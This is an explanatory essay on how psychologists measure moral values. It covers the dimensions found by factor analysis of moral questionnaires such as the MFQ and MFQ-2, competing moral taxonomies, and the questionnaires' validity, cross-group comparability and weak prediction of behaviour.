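Each added dimension fits the table a little better, so researchers need a rule for when to stop. An old rule keeps each dimension with an eigenvalue above 1, which means it accounts for more of the variation in the data than a single scale contributes. The eigenvalues for the Norwegian table are 2.66, 1.30 and three values of about 0.4 or less, so the rule keeps two dimensions, which together account for 79% of the variation.

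This calculation starts from five totals, so it could not have found more than five dimensions. Researchers have to analyze the answers to all 30 questions to learn whether the questions on care belong together. In that analysis, the eigenvalue rule tends to keep too many factors. It kept seven in the Spanish data of *Moral Foundations and Obesity*, and when the researchers forced a five-factor solution, it explained 52.1% of the variation.

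Many statisticians prefer parallel analysis, which keeps only the dimensions whose eigenvalues are larger than those from a table of random numbers of the same size. *Mapping morality with a compass* (Curry, Jones Chesters and Van Lissa, 2019) applied this method to the two halves of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. In one half, people rate how relevant various considerations are to deciding whether something is right or wrong, and in the other they agree or disagree with moral statements. Among 1,042 British adults, the relevance half gave three factors and the agreement half gave five. Among 469 Americans, the numbers were two and four. The five British factors also differed from the five that the questionnaire was designed to measure. One combined care with fairness, another concerned family, and a third consisted of a single question about gender roles.

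Researchers can also use confirmatory factor analysis, in which they specify in advance which questions belong to which factor and check how well that model reproduces the correlations. A common measure of fit, the comparative fit index, runs from 0 to 1, and researchers usually want at least 0.90. For the five-factor model, Curry and colleagues list values of 0.88 in Italy, 0.83 in New Zealand, 0.78 in Turkey and 0.68 in both Korea and Sweden. The New Zealand study, *Confirmatory Factor Analysis of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire*, also tested models with one, two and three factors on a national sample of 3,994 people. Such comparisons show which model fits best, but even that model may describe the answers poorly.

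Part of the misfit comes from the questionnaire's format. Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Morality*, analyzed answers from 464,229 people and found that their model fit much better once it allowed for the two kinds of question. People who give high ratings throughout the relevance half create correlations unrelated to any particular moral concern.

### Five dimensions or two

In the Norwegian table, care and fairness correlate at 0.61, and loyalty, authority and purity correlate with one another at 0.64 to 0.67, but correlations between the two sets are only 0.08 to 0.37. Moral foundations theorists call care and fairness the "individualizing" foundations, because they protect individuals, and call the other three "binding", because they hold groups together. A short description of a Norwegian respondent could give just an individualizing score and a binding score.

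The case for two dimensions is stronger after allowing for measurement error, which weakens the observed correlations. Each score rests on only six questions, and the internal consistency of the five scales runs from 0.62 to 0.72, where 1 would mean no error. A standard correction raises the correlation between care and fairness to 0.97 and those among the binding foundations to between 0.90 and 0.96. The correlations between the two groups rise only to between 0.12 and 0.56. The correction may be too large, because this measure of consistency tends to understate the reliability of a scale whose questions are varied. Even so, the five scores contain much less information than five independent scores would.

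Scales that correlate strongly with each other can still relate differently to other measures. In Curry and colleagues' American data, how much people valued being devout correlated at 0.59 with their ratings of purity's relevance, compared with 0.39 for authority, 0.36 for loyalty and 0.19 for care. Averaging purity, authority and loyalty into a single "binding" score would hide the difference between them.

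The two readings are compatible because five correlated factors can form two broader ones. *Moral Intuitions and Political Orientations among Norwegian Voters* (2024), the original study of these data, supports a model with five factors and also reports a clear divide between the same two groups. Two scores may be enough for a broad question about politics, but a question about religion may need a separate score for purity.

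### How the questions limit the answer

Factor analysis can only find dimensions for concerns that the questions cover. Curry and colleagues point out that the MFQ has no questions about bravery or returning favors, and mentions property only in a question about inheritance. It has two questions about family, one scored under fairness and the other under loyalty.

Factor analysis can also miss a moral principle that nearly everyone shares, because it finds the dimensions on which people differ. If everyone gave the same answer to a question about torturing children, the answers would not vary, so the question could not load on a factor.

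Researchers also choose which questions to keep. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) describe building the MFQ-2, a revised questionnaire with six scales. They wrote 116 statements for six foundations they had defined beforehand. Over several rounds in India, the United States, Iran, Ecuador and China, they dropped statements that fitted their intended factor badly or repeated one another, until about 50 remained. They then surveyed 3,902 people in 19 other countries and dropped 14 more statements that loaded on factors besides the intended one. The final 36 were bound to look more like six clean dimensions than the original 116 did, but selecting statements can't create a factor from unrelated answers.

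A factor can also be narrower than its name, depending on which questions survive. On the MFQ-2's equality scale, the three statements with loadings above 0.8 all say that people should have the same income or amount of money. A statement about sharing rewards equally when people work together loads at only 0.38. On the loyalty scale, three statements about one's country load at 0.70 or more, while a statement about loyalty among members of a sports team loads at 0.10. On the purity scale, the two statements with the highest loadings are about chastity and virginity.

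### Moral foundations, from five to six

The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph introduced moral foundations theory in 2004. They held that people judge right and wrong mainly by quick intuitions, that evolution prepared humans to develop certain kinds of intuition, and that cultures build different moralities on these intuitions. They drew their five candidate foundations from a review of work in evolutionary psychology, cultural psychology and anthropology. The theory's proponents have since called the original list somewhat arbitrary and invited others to add or merge foundations.

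Jesse Graham and colleagues then built the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) to measure the five foundations. *Latent Profile Analysis of Moral Foundations* gives typical statements from it, such as "Respect for authority is something all children need to learn". People also say whether they agree that being a team player matters more than expressing oneself (loyalty) and that compassion for the suffering is the most crucial virtue (care).

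The main change in the MFQ-2 is that it splits fairness in two. Atari and colleagues define the six scales as intuitions about the following matters:

| Scale | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Care | Avoiding emotional and physical damage to others |
| Equality | Equal treatment and equal outcomes |
| Proportionality | Rewards in proportion to merit or contribution |
| Loyalty | Cooperating with one's own group and competing with others |
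| Authority | Deference to legitimate authorities and defense of traditions |
| Purity | Avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination |

Some later papers list "fairness" among these scales, but the MFQ-2 has no fairness scale. In the example of the two casualties, a medic who thinks every patient deserves the same treatment and one who thinks the victim deserves to go first could both say they care about fairness. The first concern is closer to equality and the second to proportionality, so a single fairness score could hide the difference that decides whom they treat.

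Atari and colleagues found that people's equality and proportionality scores were only weakly correlated. The correlation averaged 0.21 across the 19 countries and ranged from −0.04 in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. Holding the other foundations constant, people who scored higher on equality placed themselves further to the political left, while those who scored higher on proportionality placed themselves further to the right.

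The broader division into two groups fared worse. In an American sample, care and equality formed one cluster and the other four foundations formed another. But when Atari and colleagues grouped scores by how strongly they were linked, they found only one dimension in 16 of the 19 countries. They found two in Ireland, New Zealand and Peru, and in Peru equality was paired with purity rather than care. The clear split in the Norwegian table may therefore be a feature of some societies rather than of moral psychology in general.

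*Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation* (Wild, Fobi and Möhring, 2025) covers a more extreme case, reanalyzing MFQ-2 answers from 1,049 trainee teachers in Ghana. A six-factor model fit better than models with one or two factors, with a comparative fit index of 0.980 against 0.956 and 0.958. But when the researchers grouped the six factors under two broader ones, individualizing and binding, those two correlated at 0.97, so they were almost the same factor. Five of the six foundations loaded above 0.90 on the broader factors, while equality loaded at only 0.41.

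These trainee teachers may differ mainly in how strongly they hold moral views of nearly every kind, except those about equality. Or some people may agree with any statement that sounds respectable. It is hard to tell these explanations apart using the MFQ-2, because agreeing with any of its 36 statements raises a score.

The list of moral foundations could still grow. Wild and colleagues cite a study in the United States and Britain in which loyalty split into loyalty to one's group and loyalty to one's nation, as the loadings of the statements about country would suggest. In *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany*, Musa, Müller and Hopp (2026) plan to compare six factors with seven in a survey of about 1,200 Germans and test whether the factors form the two broader groups. They note that researchers have also explored liberty, honor and ownership as foundations.

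### Seven kinds of cooperation

Curry and colleagues derive their list from a theory instead of a review. They hold that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, and they use game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, to identify those problems. Each arises in situations where everyone can gain by cooperating. For example, two people who fight over food may both be injured, so both do better with a peaceful way to decide who gets it.

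They identify seven solutions, each of which should produce its own moral domain:

- Helping relatives, because they share one's genes, leads to family values.
- Coordinating with others for mutual benefit leads to group loyalty.
- Exchanging favors, and withholding them from cheats, leads to reciprocity.
- Settling a conflict by displaying strength leads to the value of heroism.
- Settling it by giving way to the stronger party leads to deference.
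- Dividing a disputed resource leads to fairness.
- Leaving a resource with whoever already has it leads to property rights.

This theory has no separate domain for care. Curry and colleagues argue that people condemn some harms, such as murder, and approve of others, such as punishment or self-defense, so whether a harm is moral depends on its role in some form of cooperation. They also reject purity as a domain. They say avoiding rotten fruit is prudent, but covering one's mouth when coughing is moral because it protects other people.

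Their questionnaire follows the MFQ's two formats: people rate the relevance of considerations such as whether someone did what they had agreed to do, and rate their agreement with statements such as "You should always put the interests of your family first". The researchers kept 42 of 154 candidate questions, three for each domain in each format. Parallel analysis gave seven factors for both formats among 1,392 British adults. It gave seven for relevance among the 469 Americans but five for agreement, where loyalty merged with reciprocity and heroism with deference.

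These results are better than the MFQ's in the same research, but the comparison favored Curry and colleagues' questionnaire. They had selected their own questions so that each scale measured one thing, while they used the MFQ unchanged, and the MFQ-2 did not yet exist. Their results also pose two problems for their theory. First, people rated purity as morally relevant, which the theory did not predict. Second, people who rated fairness or property as highly relevant were not noticeably more likely to agree with the statements about it.

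The new questionnaire also wasn't clearly better than the MFQ at predicting people's other values. It did better on measures related to family, groups, heroism and property, and worse on those related to deference and fairness. Its use has spread nonetheless. Frisari, Kosic and Vecchione (2026) adapted it for Italian respondents in *Mapping Moral Dimensions in Italy*, citing problems with the MFQ in Italy.

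### Ten or nineteen values in a circle

Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist who studies values across cultures, asked more broadly what people treat as guiding principles in their lives. He reasoned that every society has to meet individuals' biological needs, coordinate their behavior and keep groups alive. In 1992 he proposed ten values that serve these ends: universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity, security, power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and self-direction. In one of his surveys, people rate the importance of items such as equality, wealth, loyalty and family security.

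Schwartz's theory also predicts how the values relate to each other. He arranged them in a circle in the order above, which closes with self-direction next to universalism. People who care more than average about one value tend to care more about its neighbors and less about the values opposite. Benevolence, or concern for people close to oneself, sits beside universalism, or concern for everyone, and both are opposite power and achievement. Researchers test the pattern by plotting the survey items as points, with more highly correlated items closer together, and checking whether the expected circle appears.

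The number of values on the circle is partly a matter of convenience, much as a compass can be divided into four directions or sixteen. In 2012 Schwartz and colleagues divided the same circle into nineteen values. They split universalism, for example, into concern for equality and justice, protection of nature, and tolerance. The circle also has two main axes, one between openness to change and conservation, and the other between self-enhancement and concern for others. Two axes, ten values or nineteen values can all describe the same data.

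To correct for people who rate everything highly, Schwartz also recommends subtracting each person's average rating from their individual ratings. The adjusted score measures how much someone values loyalty, for example, compared with other things. This makes it more useful for predicting choices between values, but it is still not a weight, because the survey gives no ranges.

His list also includes pleasure and wealth, which few people would call moral principles, but it helps describe choices in which morality competes with something else.

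### One moral theory, two dimensions

Guy Kahane, Jim Everett and colleagues took their dimensions from utilitarianism, the theory in moral philosophy that people should do whatever produces the most well-being, counting everyone equally. Psychologists had often measured utilitarian leanings with dilemmas in which someone can kill one person to save several. Kahane and colleagues objected that these dilemmas test only half of the theory, because utilitarianism also requires people to make great sacrifices for strangers.

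The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale (2018) has nine statements on two subscales. Five measure impartial beneficence, including the statement that a person must give up a leg if that is the only way to save someone else's life in an emergency. The other four measure instrumental harm, including the statement that it is right to harm an innocent person when this is necessary to help several others.

Among ordinary people, scores for impartial beneficence and instrumental harm were only weakly related. People high in impartial beneficence tended to show more empathic concern, while those high in instrumental harm tended to show less. A philosopher can derive both attitudes from a single principle, but most people who hold one do not hold the other. Psychologists may therefore need more than one dimension to describe people who partly agree with a moral theory, even if the theory rests on one principle.

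The scale makes no attempt to cover all of morality. Two people with identical scores could differ completely on loyalty, authority or purity.

### Is harm the common core?

The psychologists Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein think the longer lists miss what moral judgments have in common. In their theory of dyadic morality, people compare an act with a mental template in which someone intentionally harms a vulnerable victim. The closer the match, the more immoral the act seems. The harm only has to be perceived, so a believer who thinks blasphemy damages souls can judge it by the same template as an assault.

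Gray, Schein and Adrian Ward reported in 2014 that people who had to answer quickly were more likely to see victims in acts that researchers had designed to be offensive but harmless. This suggests that people perceive harm early and don't just invent it afterward as an excuse.

The theory can also explain political disagreement without separate foundations. *New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which liberals and conservatives shared a morality based on preventing harm but made different assumptions about who is vulnerable. If so, they disagree more about who the victims are than about values. Psychologists would still need several scores to describe this disagreement, unless people who saw one kind of victim as more vulnerable also saw every other kind as more vulnerable.

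Researchers who defend the existence of several moral foundations reply that harm explains too little if it is defined too broadly. If it covers damage to the soul, the nation and the social order, almost any condemned act will count as harmful, and researchers will still need to find out which kinds of damage bother which people. Gray and Schein accept that harm comes in different kinds but deny that each kind has its own mental mechanism.

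*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier brain research and reports that different moral concerns activate overlapping areas, which is consistent with a shared process. But researchers can tell the concerns apart from finer patterns of activity within those areas, which is consistent with separate dimensions. The review favors a graded view of several correlated dimensions.

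Questionnaires are a poor way to settle this dispute. One mechanism could produce several factors if people disagree about who can be harmed, and a culture that teaches all its values together could produce a single factor even if several mechanisms are at work. The near-perfect correlation in Ghana is therefore not evidence that harm is the common core. Atari and colleagues also found that authority had the strongest links to the other foundations in 14 of their 19 countries, and care in none. This seems to count against a theory based on harm, although Gray and Schein could reply that the care scale measures compassion, and that people may also see harm in disobedience.

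### Where the lists agree

| List | Number of dimensions | Where the list comes from | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral foundations | 5, later 6 | Review of evolutionary and cultural research | Bravery, property, returning favors; no separate family scale |
| Morality as cooperation | 7 | Game theory | Purity, and care as a separate domain |
| Schwartz's values | 10, later 19 | Needs of individuals and groups | Rules against particular acts |
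| Oxford Utilitarianism Scale | 2 | Utilitarian philosophy | Loyalty, authority, purity |
| Dyadic morality | 1 | Theory of how people perceive harm | Separate scores for different kinds of harm |

The theories overlap most consistently on groups and hierarchy. Moral foundations theory and morality as cooperation both have a dimension for loyalty and one for deference, and Schwartz's values of tradition, conformity and security are similar. *Less Is Moral* (2026) treats the moral foundations and the kinds of cooperation as largely complementary, since several foundations match kinds of cooperation and the cooperation list adds family, heroism and property.

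Most of the lists include fairness, but its meaning varies. Curry and colleagues define it as the division of a disputed resource and treat reciprocity as separate. The first MFQ grouped equality, reciprocity and just reward under one heading, while the MFQ-2 measures equal outcomes and reward for merit separately. Fairness scores from two questionnaires may therefore measure different attributes.

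Care is harder to classify. It is one of the moral foundations, but Schwartz divides it into benevolence and universalism, and it overlaps with impartial beneficence on the Oxford scale. Curry and colleagues deny that it is a single domain. This disagreement matters to a hospital that wants to score its staff on "care", because devotion to one's own patients and concern for strangers can require opposite choices when beds are short.

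Other researchers have built their lists from judgments about specific acts. Landy and Bartels (2018), in *An Empirically-Derived Taxonomy of Moral Concepts*, used people's likelihood ratings to arrange moral violations in a hierarchy, with narrow categories inside broader ones. A hierarchy has no single correct number of categories, because the count depends on the level at which one divides it.

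Over and Greenberg (2025) settled on 15 dimensions after a large American survey, described in *How To Understand Your Morality, Using Data*. They wanted to know which principles best explain why people judge the same situation differently. Each participant rated a set of moral scenarios, and they fitted a small linear model to each person's ratings to estimate how strongly each principle affected that person's judgments.

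This comes closer to finding a person's weights than asking how relevant a principle is.

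## Do moral questionnaires measure what they claim to measure?

Factor analysis can show that people's answers to several questions rise and fall together, but it doesn't show what the questions measure. Someone who scores high on "fairness" may care about fairness, support a party that talks about it, or like to agree with respectable statements. Construct validity is how well the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended concept, such as fairness.

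### What makes a score valid

Psychologists in the 1920s called a test valid if it measured what its makers intended it to measure. That definition gives no way to check a test of something unobservable. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what researchers should investigate before publishing a test. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) addressed the hardest part of that problem.

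An employer can check a test of sales ability by comparing the scores with later sales. Cronbach and Meehl call such an outside standard the criterion. Fairness has no criterion that everyone accepts. For constructs like this, they proposed that researchers spell out how they expect the construct to relate to other constructs and to things people can observe. These expected relations form what is usually called a nomological network, from the Greek for "lawful" (Trochim, *The Nomological Network*).

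Researchers might test a fairness score against a network of predictions, such as that high scorers support equal rights, object when a friend jumps a queue, and are no more talkative than other people. Each prediction that holds adds some support for the score. When one fails, researchers have to work out whether the fault lies in the questionnaire, the theory of fairness or the study. Few researchers do all this. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that researchers use the term "construct validity" widely but rarely quantify such a network, so that nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

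The psychologist Samuel Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argues that a judgment of validity should also cover the values built into a score's meaning and the social consequences of using it. Suppose a hospital hires doctors partly by a fairness score from a questionnaire that mostly asks about equal incomes. The hospital would turn away doctors who treat every patient alike but accept unequal incomes. On Messick's view, that harm counts against using the score for hiring, because it comes from a flaw in what the score measures. One can object that a thermometer is no less accurate when someone misuses the reading. But Messick (1990), in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*, treats validity as a matter of degree that new findings can raise or lower, and a score may be good enough for a survey of public opinion but too poor for hiring.

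Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden's *The concept of validity* proposes a much stricter rival definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A fairness score would be valid only if people differed in some real quality and those differences affected their answers. Correlations alone can't establish this. If party loyalty leads people both to endorse fairness on a questionnaire and to support equal rights, the network's prediction comes true even though the score measures party loyalty. And if "fairness" is only a label for a set of separate opinions, no test of it can be valid. The definition's practical weakness is that researchers who accept it still have to rely on much the same indirect evidence as everyone else.

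*The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, by the same three psychologists, warns that a factor explaining differences between people need not be a cause within any one of them. To draw conclusions about an individual, researchers have to model the processes within that person. Even a valid merit score would therefore be weak evidence that concern with merit made a particular medic treat the victim first.

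### Consistency and stability

A score has to be reliable, meaning reasonably free of random error, before it can measure anything well. One sign of reliability is internal consistency, or how closely the answers to a scale's questions agree with each other. The usual index, Cronbach's alpha, depends on the number of questions and their average correlation r. For a scale of six questions with answers in standard units,

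α = 6r / (1 + 5r).

Researchers commonly want at least 0.70, which six questions reach when their average correlation is 0.28.

Atari and colleagues gave both versions of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) to 1,410 people, most of them American. On the first version, alpha, a measure of a scale's internal consistency, was 0.67 for fairness, 0.70 for care and between 0.81 and 0.87 for the other three scales. On the MFQ-2, the range was higher, from 0.78 for proportionality to 0.89 for care. Internal consistency was also high across 19 countries, where a related index averaged between 0.82 for purity and 0.90 for care. Its lowest value was 0.73, for purity in Japan.

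Part of the gain came from dropping the questions about how relevant various considerations are, which had lowered consistency. But a scale can also become more consistent by becoming narrower. The alpha of 0.87 for equality implies an average correlation of about 0.53 between its statements, roughly twice the 0.25 for the old fairness scale. Half of the equality statements are about equal incomes, so people who agree with one will tend to agree with the others. Defenders of the first MFQ can fairly argue that its figures were lower because it asked about several kinds of fairness.

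Retest reliability is the correlation between the scores that the same people get on two occasions. Graham and colleagues gave the first MFQ twice to 123 students, about five weeks apart, and found correlations from 0.68 for fairness to 0.82 for purity. These are about as high as the scales' internal consistency would predict, so over a few weeks the scores seem to change mainly through random error. Kevin Smith and colleagues reported in 2017 that individuals' foundation scores varied substantially over longer periods, which is some evidence against a theory that traces the scores to evolved intuitions. But random error explains some of that variation, and intuitions shaped by culture could change with experience.

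### Convergent and discriminant validity

A reliable score can still measure the wrong thing. Researchers therefore check whether a score correlates with other measures of the same construct (convergent validity) and correlates less with measures of different constructs (discriminant validity).

Atari and colleagues tested both by predicting 18 correlations between the MFQ-2 and other questionnaires, three for each foundation. They registered the predictions before analyzing the answers, and 17 of the 18 held. The table shows six of the 17, with the predicted correlation in bold.

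| MFQ-2 scale | Empathic concern | Support for redistribution | Preference for merit | Group loyalty | Right-wing authoritarianism | Religiosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | **0.63** | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.02 | −0.32 | 0.01 |
| Equality | −0.01 | **0.56** | 0.42 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 0.18 |
| Proportionality | 0.14 | −0.10 | **0.50** | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Loyalty | −0.03 | 0.05 | 0.50 | **0.78** | 0.61 | 0.50 |
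| Authority | −0.09 | −0.04 | 0.44 | 0.70 | **0.69** | 0.53 |
| Purity | −0.20 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.73 | **0.72** |

The first two columns are close to ideal. People who score high on care report more sympathy for the unfortunate, and hardly any other scale correlates with that sympathy. The evidence is weaker for the scales that concern groups. The loyalty scale correlates with group loyalty, but the authority scale does so almost as strongly. Authoritarianism correlates slightly more with purity than with authority.

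Proportionality has the poorest results. It correlates at 0.50 with a preference for merit, but so does loyalty. Proportionality also correlates more strongly with the first MFQ's authority scale (0.31) than with its fairness scale (0.20), from which it was supposedly derived.

Some correlations look wrong under any theory. People who scored higher on purity also scored higher on a test of psychopathy (0.43), which includes a statement about liking to manipulate other people's feelings. Merit, a preference for rewarding qualifications and achievements instead of need, correlated at 0.42 with equality. Perhaps some people in the sample agreed with almost any statement, which would raise both scores in each pair.

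The same problem appears outside the United States. *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 in the Turkish context* (2024) covers a sample of 1,099 people matched to the population of Türkiye by age and gender. A six-factor model fit their answers very well when statements could load on more than one factor, but noticeably worse when each could load only on its own. Five statements, three of them from the authority scale, loaded more strongly on another factor than on their own. When the researchers grouped people with similar scores, they found two groups of nearly equal size, one high on all six foundations and one low on all six. They settled on a single total score. The trainee teachers in Ghana whom Wild and colleagues studied showed a similar pattern.

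Defenders of the theory can point out that it never required the foundations to be independent. Height and weight correlate too, and we still measure them separately. This defense holds if the scales predict different things, as care and purity clearly do. It is less convincing for loyalty and authority, which correlate with the other questionnaires in much the same way. Musa and colleagues plan to test the MFQ-2 in Germany against political ideology, religiosity and personality. They have published the plan before reporting any results, which makes it harder to pick out the favorable correlations afterward.

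### Can we compare groups?

Researchers often want to know whether one country or political camp values loyalty more than another. They can compare average scores only if the questionnaire has measurement invariance, which means that its scores relate to the value being measured in the same way in each group.

Suppose a loyalty scale has two statements, and people rate their agreement with each from 1 to 5. The first is that disloyalty to one's country is upsetting, and the second is that everyone should defend the country if called upon. Country X has a volunteer army. Country Y drafts every adult, so the second statement describes its law, and people there agree with it more readily than equally loyal people in Country X. Let T be a country's true average loyalty, from 0 to 10.

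| | Country X | Country Y |
|---|---|---|
| True loyalty, T | 6 | 5 |
| Average answer on disloyalty | 1 + 0.4T = 3.4 | 1 + 0.4T = 3.0 |
| Average answer on defending the country | 1 + 0.4T = 3.4 | 1.8 + 0.4T = 3.8 |
| Loyalty score | 3.4 | 3.4 |

The two countries get the same score although people in X are more loyal. Psychologists distinguish three levels of invariance, each stricter than the one before:

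- Configural invariance means that the same statements go with the same construct in both groups. It holds here, because both statements depend on loyalty in both countries.
- Metric invariance means that a given difference in the construct changes each answer by the same amount in both groups. It holds too, since the slope is 0.4 everywhere. Researchers could therefore compare how strongly loyalty is related to something else, such as voting, in the two countries.
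- Scalar invariance means that people with the same level of the construct give the same average answer to each statement, whichever group they belong to. It fails here, because the second statement starts at 1.8 in Y and 1 in X. Researchers can't compare the countries' averages without correcting for this.

The first MFQ has often failed these tests. Iurino and Saucier gave a 20-question version to students in 27 countries. In each of the first nine countries they analyzed, the five-factor model produced a correlation above 1 between two factors, which is impossible and usually means that a model has too many factors. They built a looser model from those answers and tested it in the other countries. It ran properly in six countries of the second group, where its comparative fit index was 0.87 at the configural level, 0.82 at the metric level and 0.62 at the scalar level, all below the usual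 threshold of 0.90. It ran properly in only two of the last nine countries.

The short version, the fairly small samples and the fixed order of the questions may all have worsened the MFQ's results. But two other questionnaires did better with the same students, so the survey itself is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The main reply to such results is *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable*, a 2019 analysis of 30 societies. It found the same five factors in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies as in others, which supports the theory's claim that people everywhere have these kinds of concern. But the loadings of individual questions differed, so metric invariance does not fully hold, and the reply only partly conflicts with the earlier results. Atari and colleagues also object that the analysis sorted very different societies into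 just two blocs.

Moral questionnaires can also fail within a single country. Don Davis and colleagues reported in 2016 that the five-factor model fit poorly in an American sample with many Black participants. When they tested each foundation separately, they found metric but not scalar invariance between Black and White college students. Researchers could therefore reasonably compare how a foundation relates to, say, religion in the two groups, but a difference in average scores might reflect how the students understood the questions. *Rethinking Measuring Moral Foundations in Prisoners* raises the same concern about comparing prisoners with everyone else.

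Liberals and conservatives may also have different things in mind when they answer. Jeremy Frimer and colleagues reported in 2014 that conservatives favored obedience more than liberals did when the authority was one people associate with conservatives, such as a military officer. Liberals favored it more when the authority was an environmentalist, and the two groups agreed about an office manager. If the word "authority" makes most people think of the military and police, a liberal's low score may reflect an opinion of those institutions rather than a general dislike of obedience.

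The MFQ-2 does better, at least across countries. Atari and colleagues tested it on about 200 people in each of 19 countries, using a method that tolerates small differences between groups and counts the large ones. By a common rule of thumb, up to 25% of the starting points (intercepts) may differ. Care (5%), proportionality (11%), authority (17%), equality (22%) and loyalty (just under 25%) stayed within that limit, but purity (40%) did not. The slopes (loadings) hardly differed on any scale.

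This matters most for the purity foundation. Purity scores correlated most strongly with a country's cultural distance from the United States (0.43, compared with 0.25 or less for the other foundations). A few biased statements probably don't explain the whole gap between Ireland, which averaged 2.51, and Egypt, which averaged 4.19, but the exact size of that gap means little.

Even a scale that passes an invariance test can mislead, because the test detects shifts in answers only when they differ between statements. If people in Country Y gave answers 0.4 points higher to both statements, they would look exactly like people with one more point of loyalty. Japan had the lowest average of the 19 countries on every foundation except purity. An invariance test can't show whether Japanese respondents feel less strongly about nearly all moral matters or are more reluctant to say that a statement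 describes them extremely well.

### From scores to conduct

Most evidence that moral questionnaires predict anything comes from comparing them with other questionnaires. Across 30 outcomes measured this way, Atari and colleagues found that MFQ-2 scores explained 37% of the variation on average, compared with 30% for the first version. The improvement is real, but some of the agreement arises because people are answering nearly the same question twice. For example, one MFQ-2 statement is about getting upset when some people have much more money than others, and the redistribution scale includes a statement in favor of higher taxes to help the poor.

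MFQ-2 scores correlate much more weakly with what people do than with their political views. The Turkish researchers had participants play two games with money. In one, each person chose how much to put into a common pool, which the researchers doubled and divided equally. In the other, each person chose how much to share with a passive partner. The researchers drew two participants by lottery and carried out their choices with real money. The total MFQ-2 score correlated at only 0.06 with contributions to the pool, and no single foundation's correlation exceeded 0.09 in either game. In the same sample, purity correlated at 0.28 and authority at 0.27 with right-wing views.

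Curry and colleagues' questionnaire on cooperation showed the reverse pattern. It explained less of the variation in attitudes and other measures than the MFQ-2 did (5% against 12%), but its total score correlated with contributions to the pool (0.22) and with sharing (0.15). A questionnaire about cooperation would be expected to predict behavior in a cooperation game. The comparison is also uneven, because participants rated how relevant considerations were on one questionnaire and how well statements described them personally on the other.

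Moral questionnaires also predict everyday behavior poorly. Van den Berg, Kroesen and Chorus (2022), in *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior*, report three studies in the Netherlands. Among 2,320 people, scores for care and fairness on the MFQ had no detectable relation to volunteering or to looking after someone informally. Among 1,396 people during the first COVID-19 lockdown, adding four scales from the cooperation questionnaire to age, gender and education explained a further 1.3 to 2.7 percentage points of the variation in compliance. The largest effect was a coefficient of 0.15, between fairness and keeping one's distance.

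The third study by van den Berg and colleagues, of 2,379 people, suggests a reason. General care and fairness scores were only slightly related to eating meat substitutes (coefficient 0.07). When they added questions about care and fairness toward animals, scores on those questions had a coefficient of 0.23, and the coefficient for the general scores became negligible. But even the animal scores barely predicted how often people ate chicken (−0.07).

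Van den Berg and colleagues argue that a general value affects what someone does only if the person notices that it is at stake, judges what it requires, decides to act on that judgment and follows through. Each step depends on the situation. They imagine a civil servant who puts fairness before loyalty and refuses to speed up a friend's permit. If the friend and a stranger were drowning, the same person would probably save the friend. One value can also support opposite acts. Care might lead one driver to speed a sick mother to hospital and another to keep to the limit for fear of hitting someone.

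These studies may understate how well the questionnaires predict behavior. Van den Berg and colleagues relied on people's own reports of their behavior and used short versions of both questionnaires. The four cooperation scales had low reliability, with alphas of 0.49 to 0.61. They also used only the care and fairness questions from the MFQ, so they could not test whether loyalty or purity predicts volunteering for a church.

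A more general defense is that broad traits predict patterns of behavior better than they predict single acts. Suppose a fairness score correlates at 0.2 with each of ten acts, and the acts correlate at 0.1 with each other. The score will then correlate at 0.46 with the total number of fair acts. A hospital could find the score useful for predicting how a nurse will behave over a year, even if it is a poor guide to what the nurse will do tonight. The argument fails, though, if the correlations with single acts are close to zero or change sign from one situation to the next.

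What moral questionnaire scores predict does seem to change with the situation. In *On the determinants of other-regarding behavior*, Burr, O'Grady and colleagues (2019) directly observed whether people returned a follow-up survey and how much they gave to charity. People with high individualizing scores (care and fairness) were more likely to return the survey, and those with high binding scores, especially on authority, were less likely to. Individualizing scores also predicted larger donations, but only when the list of charities included none for veterans. When it did include one, loyalty predicted larger donations and authority predicted smaller ones. The scores were clearly related to behavior, which counts against dismissing them, but using them to forecast donations would have required knowing which charities were on offer.

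Measures of moral identity have the same problem as lists of moral foundations. Moral identity is how central being a moral person is to someone's view of themselves. Hertz and Krettenauer (2016), in *Does moral identity effectively predict moral behavior?*, combined the results of many studies and found that moral identity is related to moral behavior but predicts it no better than other psychological constructs do.

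### Do moral scores cause political views?

The best-established finding from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire is that its scores correlate with politics. In the United States, liberals score slightly higher on care and fairness, and conservatives score higher on loyalty, authority and purity. Moral foundations theorists argue that people's intuitions draw them to one side or the other. But the same correlation would appear if people first picked a side and then learned its moral vocabulary.

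Some of the link between foundation scores and politics could also come from overlap between the questions. People taking the first Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) rate how much they agree that it is wrong for rich children to inherit fortunes while poor children inherit nothing. Their answer is already a political opinion, so it can hardly count as an independent cause of one. Defenders note that foundation scores predict people's positions on particular disputes even after researchers control for ideology, age, gender and church attendance. This makes it less likely that the scores only measure how liberal someone is, but it doesn't settle whether people's moral views or their politics came first.

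Surveying the same people more than once gives better evidence. In 2019 Peter Hatemi, Charles Crabtree and Kevin Smith analyzed two such surveys and a nationally representative one. They concluded that ideology predicts people's later moral intuitions, contrary to the usual reading of the theory. Smith and colleagues had earlier found little sign that changes in foundation scores led to changes in political attitudes.

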